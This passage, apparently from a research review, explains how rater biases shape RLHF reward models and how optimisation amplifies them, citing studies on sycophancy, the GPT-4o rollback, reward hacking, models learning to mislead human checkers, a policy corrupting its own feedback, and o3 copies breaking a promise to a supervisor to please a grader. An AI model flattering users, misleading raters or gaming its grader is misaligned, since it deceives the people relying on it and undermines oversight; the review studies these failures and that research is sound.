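The formula requires consistent rankings and also constrains how strong each preference can be. With β = 1, if A beats B 73% of the time, A's reward is one unit higher than B's. If B also beats C 73% of the time, A's reward must be two units higher than C's, and A must beat C 88% of the time. If instead A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 60% of comparisons, no set of rewards can produce the pattern. With equally many comparisons of each pair, the best fit gives all three answers the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair, so the reward model captures none of the preferences.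 Such a cycle can arise even if every rater is consistent. If one rater ranks the answers A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A.

The third assumption matters when raters pick from several answers at once. Besides the decoy effect, *DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the compromise effect, in which extreme options make a middle one more attractive, and the similarity effect, in which similar options take support from each other. Suppose raters split evenly between a blunt answer and a gentle one, and the developer adds a second, nearly identical gentle answer. The formula predicts that each answer will get a third of the choices. If the raters who prefer gentle answers split evenly between the two, the blunt answer gets 50% and the gentle ones get 25% each. With β = 1, a model fitted to these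 choices scores the blunt answer ln 2, or about 0.7 units, above each gentle one, although raters were evenly split between blunt and gentle.

The fourth assumption may not hold, since the same person can be reliable on recipes and erratic on tax law. Liu and colleagues describe extensions that estimate a separate β for each rater or let β vary with the type of question. But no value of β can represent an error that favours one side. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of a fixed β and proposes lowering β for comparisons that look biased.

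### How a bias becomes part of the reward

Suppose that raters respond to quality as the formula predicts, but also feel a pull towards some surface feature f, such as length. If b is the strength of the pull, their choices follow

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[β(r(A) − r(B)) + b(f(A) − f(B))]))

Rearranging the expression in square brackets gives

β[(r(A) + (b/β)f(A)) − (r(B) + (b/β)f(B))]

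This is the ordinary noisy-rational expression for a different reward:

fitted reward = r + (b/β)f

A biased rater with reward r therefore makes every choice with the same probability as an unbiased rater whose reward is r + (b/β)f. As the data accumulate, the developers' estimate converges not to r but to r + (b/β)f, plus an arbitrary constant.

A reward model can learn a rater's bias only if it can represent the feature behind that bias, and it usually can. Liu and colleagues describe a simple reward model as a weighted sum of features that a language model computes from the prompt and the answer. LLaMA 7B, a fairly small open model, computes 4,096 of these features. Logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, then fits the weights using the differences between two answers' features. If some combination of the features tracks length, the regression gives it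 the weight that best predicts the rater's choices, even if part of that weight comes from bias.

With β = 1 and b = 1.5, the numbers match the earlier example of an agreeable answer. If A is truly better by one unit but B is longer by one unit, A wins only 38% of comparisons, and the fitted reward is half a unit higher for B.

Testing the reward model on new comparisons from the same raters would not reveal the bias. The true reward predicts that raters will choose A 73% of the time, but they choose it 38% of the time, as the biased reward predicts. A developer who picks the reward model that best predicts human choices will therefore pick the biased one.

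Random errors have a much milder effect. Suppose that there is no pull towards length, but 20% of the labels get flipped by accident. A then wins

0.73 × 0.8 + 0.27 × 0.2 ≈ 0.64

or 64% of the time. The fitted difference shrinks from 1 to about 0.57, but A stays ahead. The same holds for any pair and any rate of random flips below one half. Flips do compress large differences more than small ones. Even a vastly better answer can win only 80% of comparisons, so the fitted difference for a single pair never exceeds ln 4, or about 1.4 units.

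The ratio b/β also shows that unreliable judgement can make a bias worse. Suppose tired raters become less sensitive to quality, so β falls from 1 to 0.5, but they favour length as much as before. The reward for an extra unit of length then doubles from 1.5 to 3, and an answer that is one unit longer can beat one that is almost three units better. If careful raters have a β of 3, the same preference for length adds only half a unit of reward, and A wins 82% of comparisons despite being shorter. A developer can reduce the bias in the reward by helping raters judge quality, even if they like length as much as before.

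### Values or mistakes?

A developer who knew b could subtract the length term from the fitted reward. But the comparisons show only the total weight on length, which is 1.5 in the example. Raters would make the same choices whether that weight came entirely from bias, entirely from valuing length (perhaps because they like thorough explanations), or from both.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this problem. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's skills and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour. They assume the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so that more data could not help.

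Any reward function fits a rater's behaviour if the observer may freely choose the planner, which is the process that turns a reward function into behaviour. A rater who always picks the longer answer might want nothing and pick by reflex, might want long answers and choose perfectly, or might hate long answers and irrationally pick the worse option every time. Without an assumption about the planner, an AI that optimises its best guess at the reward function can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible loss.

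Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists often do with such problems, does not work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function (their Kolmogorov complexity). In the simplest pair that fits the behaviour, running the planner on the reward function generates the behaviour. A few more lines of code turn that behaviour into any of the three explanations above, so each of them is at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair.

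The true explanation is probably much longer than the crude ones, because it has to specify the person's biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. A preference for short programs therefore favours the crude explanations. It also can't determine whether the person likes or dislikes something, because reversing both the true reward function and the true planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and barely lengthens the program.

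The first half of this argument is a proof that holds for any programming language in which the conversions are short. The second half, that the true explanation is long, is only a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence that people disagree about what counts as rational.

Yet people infer what others want every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that nobody could learn these assumptions from observation alone. They hope that a few minimal assumptions of this kind would let an observer infer the rest from enough data.

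One such assumption about raters might be that padding has no value. A developer could then show raters pairs of answers that differ only in padding, and treat any preference for the padded version as bias. Another is that people try to follow instructions. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues rely on this in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. They tell people which reward to pursue, ask for feedback based on that reward, and estimate β from how well the feedback fits it. Either assumption could be wrong about a particular rater, but both are much weaker than assuming that raters make only random errors.

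### What a wrong model of the rater costs

No developer will ever have a perfect model of raters, so it matters how much a small mistake in the model can distort the reward. Most of the theory on this question comes from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people want from their actions, such as how they drive, rather than from comparisons. The results are still relevant because choosing between two options is also an action.

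Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a tiny error in the model of a person can, in the worst case, cause a very large error in the inferred reward. For any set of observed actions on a continuous scale, they construct an imaginary person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes, but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. The construction is contrived. In their example, the person favours the observed action by a factor of a billion, but only within a minute range around it, and only if the person's reward lies at one extreme. This hardly changes the person's overall behaviour, but it makes the observed action strong evidence for the extreme reward, and inference based on the assumed model doesn't take that evidence into account.

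Their second theorem covers better-behaved people. It requires, roughly, that making an option more rewarding never turns people away from it. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla, for instance, should not switch to vanilla because chocolate has become even better. Under a precise version of this condition,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average gap between real and assumed behaviour

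where the gap is a Kullback–Leibler divergence and c is a positive number that measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving the gap halves the largest error that the theorem allows.

That is encouraging for anyone trying to improve a model of raters, but it does not make an inaccurate model safe. The length-biased rater above satisfies the chocolate condition, since making A better always makes the rater more likely to choose it. Yet the formula predicts that A will win 73% of the time, when it actually wins 38%. Because this gap is large, the theorem allows a large error.

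Hong and colleagues also ran experiments, mostly with simulated biases. In the one with real people, ten participants played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a system that assumed near-perfect play wrongly inferred where they were trying to land. The error shrank as the researchers moved the assumed model step by step towards the players' actual behaviour. This was a fairly easy test, because the system had to infer only one number (the position of the pad) and its final model copied the players' behaviour.

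Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to Hong and colleagues' use of squared distance to measure error. Multiplying every reward by ten produces a large squared distance but doesn't change which answer is better. Two sets of very small rewards can also be close together and still rank everything in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate use a distance that ignores scale. It is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies identically and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. By this measure, even the slightest departure from the noisy-rational model can produce an error close to 1.

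This can happen when a rater is nearly indifferent between two options. With β = 1, a rater who prefers A by 0.001 units picks it 50.025% of the time, and one who prefers B by the same amount picks A 49.975% of the time. A tiny error in the model is enough to mistake one rater for the other, and the new measure counts this as the largest possible mistake because the order of A and B is reversed. But neither rater would care much about the difference, so this kind of example is less alarming than the theorem sounds.

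Another result in the same paper is more worrying for long tasks. People usually value a reward less if it comes later, and a model of their behaviour needs a discount rate to describe how much less. Skalse and Abate prove that if this rate is even slightly wrong, the error can reach 0.5. This is because a reward function can contain large terms that cancel exactly at one discount rate but leave a remainder at a slightly different one. If the terms are large enough, the remainder can outweigh everything else. Ratings of a single answer involve no such delay, but judgements of an AI agent's work over hundreds of steps might. Both theorems allow almost any reward function, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that ruling some out in advance could remove the worst cases.

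### Which errors are harmless

An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022), identifies exactly which errors the noisy-rational model can tolerate, depending on what the developer needs from the reward. If the inferred reward only has to produce the correct best policy, the model tolerates any behaviour in which people choose the best action more often than any other. If the reward has to rank all policies correctly, the only harmless error is a wrong value of β.

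The second condition is strict because it requires β to be the same in every situation. Suppose that raters have a β of 0.5 on medical questions and 1 on small talk, but the developer assumes 1 throughout. Policy X is better than policy Y by one unit on medical questions and worse by 0.8 units on small talk. If the two kinds of question are equally common, X is better by 0.1 units on average. The fitted reward halves the medical difference to 0.5, so Y scores higher by 0.15 on average. The raters have no bias, and the reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly. It still gives the worse policy a higher average score because it undervalues improvements on the questions that raters find hard.

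### Learning more from biased choices

A developer can estimate how much better one answer is than another only because real raters sometimes pick the worse one, and do so less often when the difference is large. A perfectly rational rater who never made a mistake would pick the better answer every time, whether it was better by 0.1 units or by 10. The developer could learn the order of the answers from those choices, but not the distances between them.

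Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that systematic biases can be informative too. In one of their simulations, an observer watches a driver merge into traffic and tries to infer which of four reward settings the driver has. The settings include how much the driver cares about speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way under all four, so the observer gains less than 0.01 bits of the two bits needed to identify the setting. A driver who plans only three steps ahead will leave the road to overtake if they care enough about speed, so an observer who knows that this driver is short-sighted gains about one bit.

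This works only if the observer knows about the bias. When Chan and colleagues had the observer treat biased people as noisy-rational, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond their planning horizon. The observer wrongly concludes that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one.

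The observer often did better than this by assuming the right type of bias, even with the wrong strength. A developer who knows that raters prefer longer answers might therefore benefit from modelling that bias, even with only a rough estimate of b. These results all come from simulations. Chan and colleagues explain that a test with real people would be hard to interpret, because nobody has independent access to a person's true reward function to check the inference against.

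### Judging decisions instead of results

Raters may also judge a different quantity from the one that developers assume. Sometimes they compare parts of a longer task, such as two clips of a robot or two excerpts from a coding agent's work. Developers usually assume that raters add up the rewards earned within each excerpt. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people respond more to regret, meaning how far the decisions in the excerpt fall short of the best ones available. If chance plays no part in the task,

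regret = V(start) − (rewards earned in the excerpt + V(end))

where V is the total reward that a perfect player could still earn from that point.

Suppose a robot in a maze loses one unit of reward per step until it finds the exit. Two clips each start five steps from the exit and last two steps. In the first clip, the robot moves towards the exit and ends up three steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. In the second clip, it goes the wrong way and ends up seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The rewards add up to −2 in both clips, so the usual model predicts an even split. With β = 1, the regret model predicts that people will choose the first clip 98% of the time, which seems much closer to what they would do.

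Knox and colleagues collected preferences from people who watched clips of a grid-based game. The regret model predicted these preferences better than summed reward did, and the rewards learned with it produced better policies. The researchers also proved that, with unlimited comparisons, the regret model recovers a reward function with the correct optimal policies, whereas summed reward sometimes does not. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but a system assumes summed reward. The system then learns how each step compares with the best possible step and treats that comparison as the step's reward.

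The two models agree if both excerpts start from the same point, both run to the end of the task, and chance plays no part. Two complete answers to the same prompt roughly meet these conditions, so the problem mainly affects ratings of unfinished work. The regret model also assumes that raters can recognise a good decision. A rater who doesn't know where the exit is can't tell which robot is heading towards it, and one who can't follow an agent's code may judge the code by its visible results.

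### Is the simple model good enough for ranking?

Defenders of the noisy-rational model can accept most of these criticisms and reply that developers don't need exact rewards, as long as better answers score higher than worse ones.

Ghosal and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this view. They simulated people with several systematic biases, such as short-sightedness, and inferred their rewards with the ordinary noisy-rational model. Estimating β from each person's feedback, instead of setting it to 1, improved the inferences even though the model did not represent the biases. A study with real participants supported this. Overestimating β did much more harm than underestimating it, because a model that assumes people are more rational than they are treats their mistakes as strong evidence of what they want.

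This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's result that a wrong β is harmless, because the two findings apply to different amounts of data. Skalse and Abate assume unlimited data, in which case a wrong β changes only the scale of the inferred rewards. Ghosal and colleagues inferred each reward from five pieces of feedback, so the weight given to each piece mattered a great deal. Developers who fit a flexible reward model to many thousands of comparisons are closer to the unlimited-data case, so they have less to gain from adjusting a single β.

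Fitting β also can't correct errors that consistently favor one kind of answer. Suppose one answer in every pair is better by one unit, and it is one unit longer than the other in half the pairs and one unit shorter in the rest. With β = 1 and b = 1.5, the better answer wins 92% of the time when it is longer and 38% when it is shorter, or 65% overall. A developer who knew the true rewards and fitted β to these choices would get 0.62. This is a fair summary of the raters' average reliability, but they still choose the worse answer most of the time when it is longer.

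Skalse and Abate's condition for finding the best policy offers a more exact test of the defence. Applied to comparisons, it requires the better answer to win more than half the time. Raters with 20% random flips pass, since A still wins 64%. Raters with a pull towards length pass only if

(b/β) × difference in length < difference in quality

A bias toward longer answers would probably leave the order of many pairs unchanged. In Chatbot Arena, longer answers have an average advantage of about 0.3 units. Even if this were entirely bias, it would reverse the order only where the better answer led by less than 0.3 units. Those pairs would be close even without the bias, with the better answer winning less than 57% of the time.

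For one mild bias and typical pairs of answers, the simple model probably ranks most pairs correctly. But 0.3 is an average, and the pull is stronger when the answers differ more in length or when several biases favour the same answer. Developers also use the reward model to score new answers during training, and some of these may be far longer or more flattering than any the raters compared.

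## How training enlarges a rater's errors

A reward model can rank most of the raters' pairs correctly and still mislead training, which searches for answers with the highest score. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and a thorough search will find overrated answers even if they are rare.

This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops working well once people aim at it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual pattern. Early in training, higher scores go with better answers. Strong optimisation then pushes the policy towards kinds of answer that were rare in the reward model's training data, and superficial features dominate the scores of those answers. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises while the answers get worse.

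### Picking the best of many answers

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose

score = quality + b × style

where style is a feature that raters overvalue, such as length or flattery, and b is the strength of their bias. Suppose also that quality and style each follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution across the policy's answers, with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the correlation between them is ρ. The expected quality of the chosen answer is then

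m × (1 + bρ) / √(1 + b² + 2bρ)

Here m is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, about 2.34 for n = 64. The fraction is the correlation between score and quality. On average, the chosen answer's score is m standard deviations above the mean score, and its quality is m times the correlation, in standard deviations above the mean quality.

| b | ρ | Random pairs ranked correctly | Change in quality (n = 64) | Change in style | Change in score |
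|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | +2.34 | 0 | +2.34 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 91% | +2.24 | +0.67 | +2.44 |
| 1 | 0 | 75% | +1.65 | +1.65 | +3.31 |
| 2 | −0.6 | 46% | −0.29 | +2.03 | +3.77 |

A bias of 0.3 reduces the possible gain in quality by only 4%, but it moves style by two thirds of a standard deviation, which can make rare behaviour much more common. If the most flattering 2.3% of the policy's answers are objectionable, about 8.5% of the chosen answers will be.

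Quality falls only if it trades off against style, as accuracy does against flattery when the user is wrong. With ρ = −0.6, any b above 1.67 makes the chosen answer worse than a random one. The score rises most in this case, so a developer who watched only the score would prefer the worst reward model.

In this toy model, a larger n makes a gain or a loss bigger but never turns one into the other. With real answers, a larger n can turn a gain into a loss if quality and style trade off only among extreme answers.

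### Swapped labels

Besides the choice-blindness study, Wu ran training experiments that show how easily the usual checks miss a damaged reward model. Wu took about 160,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public dataset, swapped the labels on a random share, and trained reward models of two sizes on the result. The test comparisons kept their original labels.

Swapping 16.3% of the labels halved the smaller model's average score gap between preferred and rejected answers, while the larger model's gap halved at 32.6%. Under the noisy-rational formula, the gap for close pairs would halve at 25%. Accuracy, the share of test pairs that the model ranked as the raters had, fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, which few developers would notice. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so the gaps can shrink a lot before accuracy falls much.

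Randomly swapping 30% of the labels raised the correlation between an answer's length and its score from 0.16 to 0.29, even though random errors should mostly average out. Length may be so easy to learn that the reward model still picks it up when the swaps obscure subtler signals. If so, noisy ratings can make a reward model rely more on a bias it already has.

The damage also depends heavily on which labels are wrong. When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the largest gaps, the reward models kept most of what they had learned. They lost nearly all of it when Wu swapped the 30% with the smallest gaps. This is a problem because raters make most of their mistakes on close pairs. But Wu reversed every pair in the chosen group, whereas real raters get many close pairs right, so the experiment exaggerates the damage they would do.

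Wu then used the damaged reward models for best-of-n sampling, with 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and graded the chosen answers with a reward model trained on clean labels. At 50% corruption, where the labels contain no information, the chosen answers were no better than random ones. The damaged model's scores for the chosen answers still rose as n grew, because the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first 32. The grading model was trained on the original raters' labels, so this experiment measures the harm from the swaps but not any harm from the raters' own biases.

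A search can also exploit reward model preferences that probably didn't come from any rater. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) edited one feature of an answer at a time and compared the scores from a leading open reward model. On questions about political opinions, the model gave higher scores to answers with triple spaces between words. On questions about made-up events, adding invented details raised the score by an average of 2.5 units, although an AI judge preferred that version only 16% of the time.

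### What the drift penalty limits

Developers seldom stop at picking the best of 64 answers. They train the policy, with a penalty τ for drifting from the starting model. If this training works perfectly, it multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(score/τ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this to work out how the frequency of any behaviour changes:

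change in frequency = Cov(behaviour, e^(score/τ)) / average of e^(score/τ)

The covariance and the average are taken over the starting model's answers. A behaviour becomes more common if the answers that show it have a higher average e^(score/τ) than those that don't.

In the earlier example, raters chose an agreeable but wrong answer 62% of the time, so its fitted reward was half a unit higher. Suppose the starting model agrees with the user's mistake in 20% of its answers, and all agreeing answers have this half-unit advantage. With τ = 1, training raises the share to 29%. With τ = 0.25 it becomes 65%, and with τ = 0.1 it becomes 97%, so the model agrees with the mistake almost every time even though raters chose the agreeable answer only 62% of the time.

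The penalty limits how far the policy moves but doesn't change the direction. Shapira and colleagues point out that when a model is already confident of the right answer, whatever the user believes, training has little agreement to amplify. This protection weakens as the penalty weakens. A model that agrees with the user only 1% of the time at the start would still reach 60% at τ = 0.1.

Weakening the penalty can even reverse the direction in which agreement changes, because a few answers with extreme scores come to dominate the average. Suppose every correction scores 0, while 99% of agreeing answers score −1 and the other 1% score 3. The average agreeing answer then scores almost a full unit below a correction. If agreement starts at 20%, it falls to 12% at τ = 1 but rises to 51% at τ = 0.5, because training with the weaker penalty puts much more weight on the rare agreeing answers that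 score 3.

Shapira and colleagues also measured how often real reward models favour agreement. For questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer, they had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest. Because the model was explicitly told to agree or correct, its replies may differ from what a model would write unprompted.

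### Sycophancy from ratings

Researchers suspected that human ratings encouraged sycophancy well before OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and looked for a cause in 15,000 human comparisons. They had GPT-4 describe each pair of answers by 23 features, then fitted a model that used those features to predict which answer raters chose. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, but no single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by more than about 6%, and raters also rewarded truthfulness.

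Optimisation had mixed effects on sycophancy in the same study. Best-of-n sampling with Claude 2's reward model made two kinds of sycophancy less common, while some kinds increased during reinforcement learning. In a harder test, a model instructed to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 answers to each of a set of common misconceptions. On the most difficult misconceptions, the answer that Claude 2's reward model scored highest endorsed the misconception about 75% of the time. A perfect judge of truth, choosing from the same answers, would have reduced this to about 25%. In this test, the reward model mostly failed by not removing sycophancy that was already there.

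Feedback training can also make wrong answers harder to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to check a model's answers. Feedback training made the model more convincing but no better at the tasks. People's rate of approving wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems. The time limit matters because raters who are paid by the task also have reason to hurry.

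The GPT-4o update of April 2025 exposed a mass audience to the problem. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. The company had no launch test for sycophancy, and the results of its other behaviour tests had generally looked good. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its user forum, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In its fuller account, it added that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

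According to the best-of-n formula, changes that are harmless individually can do harm together. Suppose ρ = −0.6 and each of three changes adds 0.6 to b. Picking the best of 64 answers then raises quality by 1.87 with only one of the changes, but lowers it by 0.13 with all three. OpenAI hasn't published figures that would show whether its own changes combined like this.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) suggest in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, that raters on the whole have only a modest preference for agreement. They used an AI grader to score how strongly each answer agreed with the user. They then took the share of pairs in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer and subtracted the share in which raters preferred the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's dataset, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in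 Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. The difference was often largest where the user was right and agreement was the proper response.

This weakens the claim that raters simply want flattery, but a small average can hide a strong preference in some cases. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's dataset and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own prompts, as do ChatGPT users who click thumbs-up. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this arrangement produces more sycophancy, because people who hold a misconception tend to prefer answers that share it. The results for moral and interpersonal claims fit the conjecture, though the datasets differ in many other ways.

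Training can amplify a judge's leaning even when the judge is an AI instead of a human rater. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model against an AI judge whose instructions emphasised either a value, such as supportiveness, or its opposite. After 10 training steps, emphasising the value produced 0.3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than emphasising its opposite. After 1,000 steps the gap was 3 points, and it was positive for all 20 values tested. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to encourage agreement, and 20 random values gave gaps in both directions. The experiment doesn't measure how often developers write instructions that lean this way.

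### When the policy's own answers skew the ratings

A trait can also spread when raters don't favor it, as long as it tends to accompany quality. When b = 0 in the best-of-n formula, the score equals quality. If ρ = 0.5, picking the best of 64 answers still raises style by 0.5 × 2.34 = 1.17 standard deviations.

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) show in *Alignment Tampering* that a policy can corrupt its own feedback training, because the answers being compared are usually its own. They built a model that, when a prompt contained the words "can you", wrote either good answers that mentioned "AI" or poor answers that did not. GPT-4.1 ranked the answers in place of human raters. When two answers were otherwise similar, it preferred the one without "AI" 79% of the time. But in 41% of the pairs used for training, only the preferred answer mentioned "AI", while in 0.1% only the rejected answer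 did. A survey of human raters gave a similar imbalance.

The preference data didn't separate the keyword from answer quality, so the reward model learned to reward both. When two answers were otherwise similar, it scored the one with the keyword higher 77% of the time. Training then raised the share of answers that mentioned "AI" from 19% to 100%. Best-of-n sampling also amplified nine other traits, including sexism, promotion of Coca-Cola and a drive for self-preservation. Using outside reward models that penalized the keyword didn't help, because they still gave higher scores to the better answers, which contained it.

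Despite its name, "alignment tampering" doesn't require a model to have intentions or be aware of training. It does require the link between trait and quality. When Hahm and colleagues made the two kinds of answer equally good, the keyword did not spread. They created the link themselves and leave open whether it arises in ordinary training. Even an uncommon link could matter, because the effect appeared once skewed pairs made up 5% of an otherwise normal dataset.

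### Learning what the grader rewards

In all these cases, training makes highly scored answers more common without the policy representing who scores them or why. A capable model might also learn a more general strategy of working out what the grader wants and supplying it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that does what its developer intends whenever the grader rewards what the developer intends.

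The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore separated what the automated grader rewards from what OpenAI's leadership wants. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training, and trained copies of each on invented documents such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while the leadership wants honesty, and another learned the reverse. The researchers then gave the copies a coding task that required them to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool but could be finished only by using it.

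Among copies of an early version of the model, 40% broke the promise if they had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 24% if they had learned that it rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. In tests with neutral choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code, the grader's supposed preference also gained influence relative to those of users and leadership as training went on. Results changed much less for conflicts between preferences that didn't involve the grader.

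These results come from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and the grader in the documents was a program, so they are not direct evidence about human raters. They do suggest that rating errors could also grow when a model acts on its beliefs about the grader. Such a model could exploit a weakness it knows about in situations that no rating covered, whereas a model that has learned only to write long answers will make that mistake where length was rewarded.

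### Fresh ratings and other remedies

If the policy has begun to produce answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, developers can collect new comparisons of its current answers and retrain the reward model. This should work well against mistakes that a rater would see and mark down, such as the triple spaces, but it can't remove a bias that the raters themselves hold. Retraining also makes the outcome depend on how the policy and the reward model adapt to each other.

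Hahm and colleagues tested whether five rounds of fresh ratings would stop the keyword "AI" from spreading. The second and third rounds made no difference, the fourth slowed the spread, and the fifth largely suppressed it. By then the best policies mentioned "AI" in nearly every answer, so both answers in most new pairs contained it, and choosing between them did not reward the keyword. But the answers also improved more slowly in the fifth round. Reward models designed to resist exploitation had a similar tradeoff. Two of them held the keyword to 59% and 67% of answers, but the resulting policies beat the starting model only 64% and 70% of the time. With a third, every answer contained the keyword, and the policy won more than 90% of comparisons.

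Shapira and colleagues propose a narrower correction, which subtracts just enough from the score of agreeing answers to stop agreement with false beliefs from rising. In the example with the half-unit advantage, that amount is half a unit. They prove that this correction changes the trained policy as little as possible, but they have not tested it in training. The correction requires a detector that can recognise agreement with a false belief, including agreement conveyed through selective emphasis. Training against an imperfect detector can lead the policy to exploit the detector's mistakes.

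OpenAI responded to the GPT-4o episode partly by relying less on scores. It now promises to block a launch over problems with deception or personality, even if these are hard to measure and the trial with users looks good.

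## Correcting for bias in the reward model and in the rating task

A launch test or a penalty on agreement deals with one failure the developer already knows about. A more general remedy would keep biases out of the reward. Some researchers keep the ratings and fit them with a more realistic model of the rater. Others keep the simple model and change the rating task so that raters' behavior fits it better.

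### Estimating each rater's reliability

The smallest change to the noisy-rational formula is to estimate β separately for each rater or type of feedback, which changes how much each choice counts. Suppose a developer wants to know whether A is one unit better than B or B is one unit better than A. When a rater picks A, the odds in favour of A are multiplied by e^β, which is about 20 for a careful rater with a β of 3 and about 1.6 for a careless one with a β of 0.5. Six such careless raters picking B would therefore cancel out one careful rater picking A.

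Ghosal and colleagues, who estimated β from feedback on known rewards, found that the main danger was overestimating it. If A is better than B by one unit, a rater with a β of 1 picks B 27% of the time, but a rater with a β of 10 does so 0.005% of the time. A system that assumes a β of 10 will therefore treat a single mistake as almost conclusive evidence that B is better.

The user study had only seven participants, who steered through a grid with deliberately slippery controls and also compared pairs of routes. Fitting β helped the system learn from the steering but made little difference when it learned from the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Feedback training also relies on comparisons, but two legal opinions are much harder to compare than two routes on a grid.

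Fitting β also failed for one of the simulated biases, a tendency to overestimate the chance of good outcomes. The best value of β varied from one reward to the next, so a value measured on one task was little use on another. Similarly, a β measured on a rater's answers to trivia questions may reveal little about how reliably the same person judges a letter of condolence. If a developer has no questions with known answers and measures reliability by agreement among raters, those who share the most common bias will look the most reliable.

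### Learning the bias from data

A developer could try to learn the raters' biases instead of guessing them. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the appeal with the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but a system that assumed a different bias, such as too strong a preference for immediate rewards, might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night.

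Since a person's wants can't be told apart from their mistakes by behaviour alone, the researchers had to assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also had to assume either that the system is given the person's goals in some of those tasks, or that the person plans close to optimally. They then trained a neural network to imitate how simulated people with various biases planned routes on a grid, and used it to infer what those people were trying to reach.

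Learning the bias could work better than assuming the wrong one, but the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and the loss in accuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. This was true even when the system knew some of the rewards. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, systems would need both data and known facts about human biases.

The planning problem matters less for ratings of text, because choosing between two finished answers doesn't require a plan. A developer could show raters pairs of answers that are equally good but differ by one unit of length. If raters choose the longer answer 82% of the time, their bias towards length is ln(82/18), or about 1.5 units of reward. Subtracting 1.5 per unit of length from the fitted reward then recovers the true reward.

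This correction requires someone to confirm that the answers are equally good, and the bias towards length to be the same in other tasks. Shah and colleagues warn that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. If the bias is only 0.5 on medical questions, subtracting 1.5 puts a short answer one unit above an equally good longer one.

### Asking an AI which choices to trust

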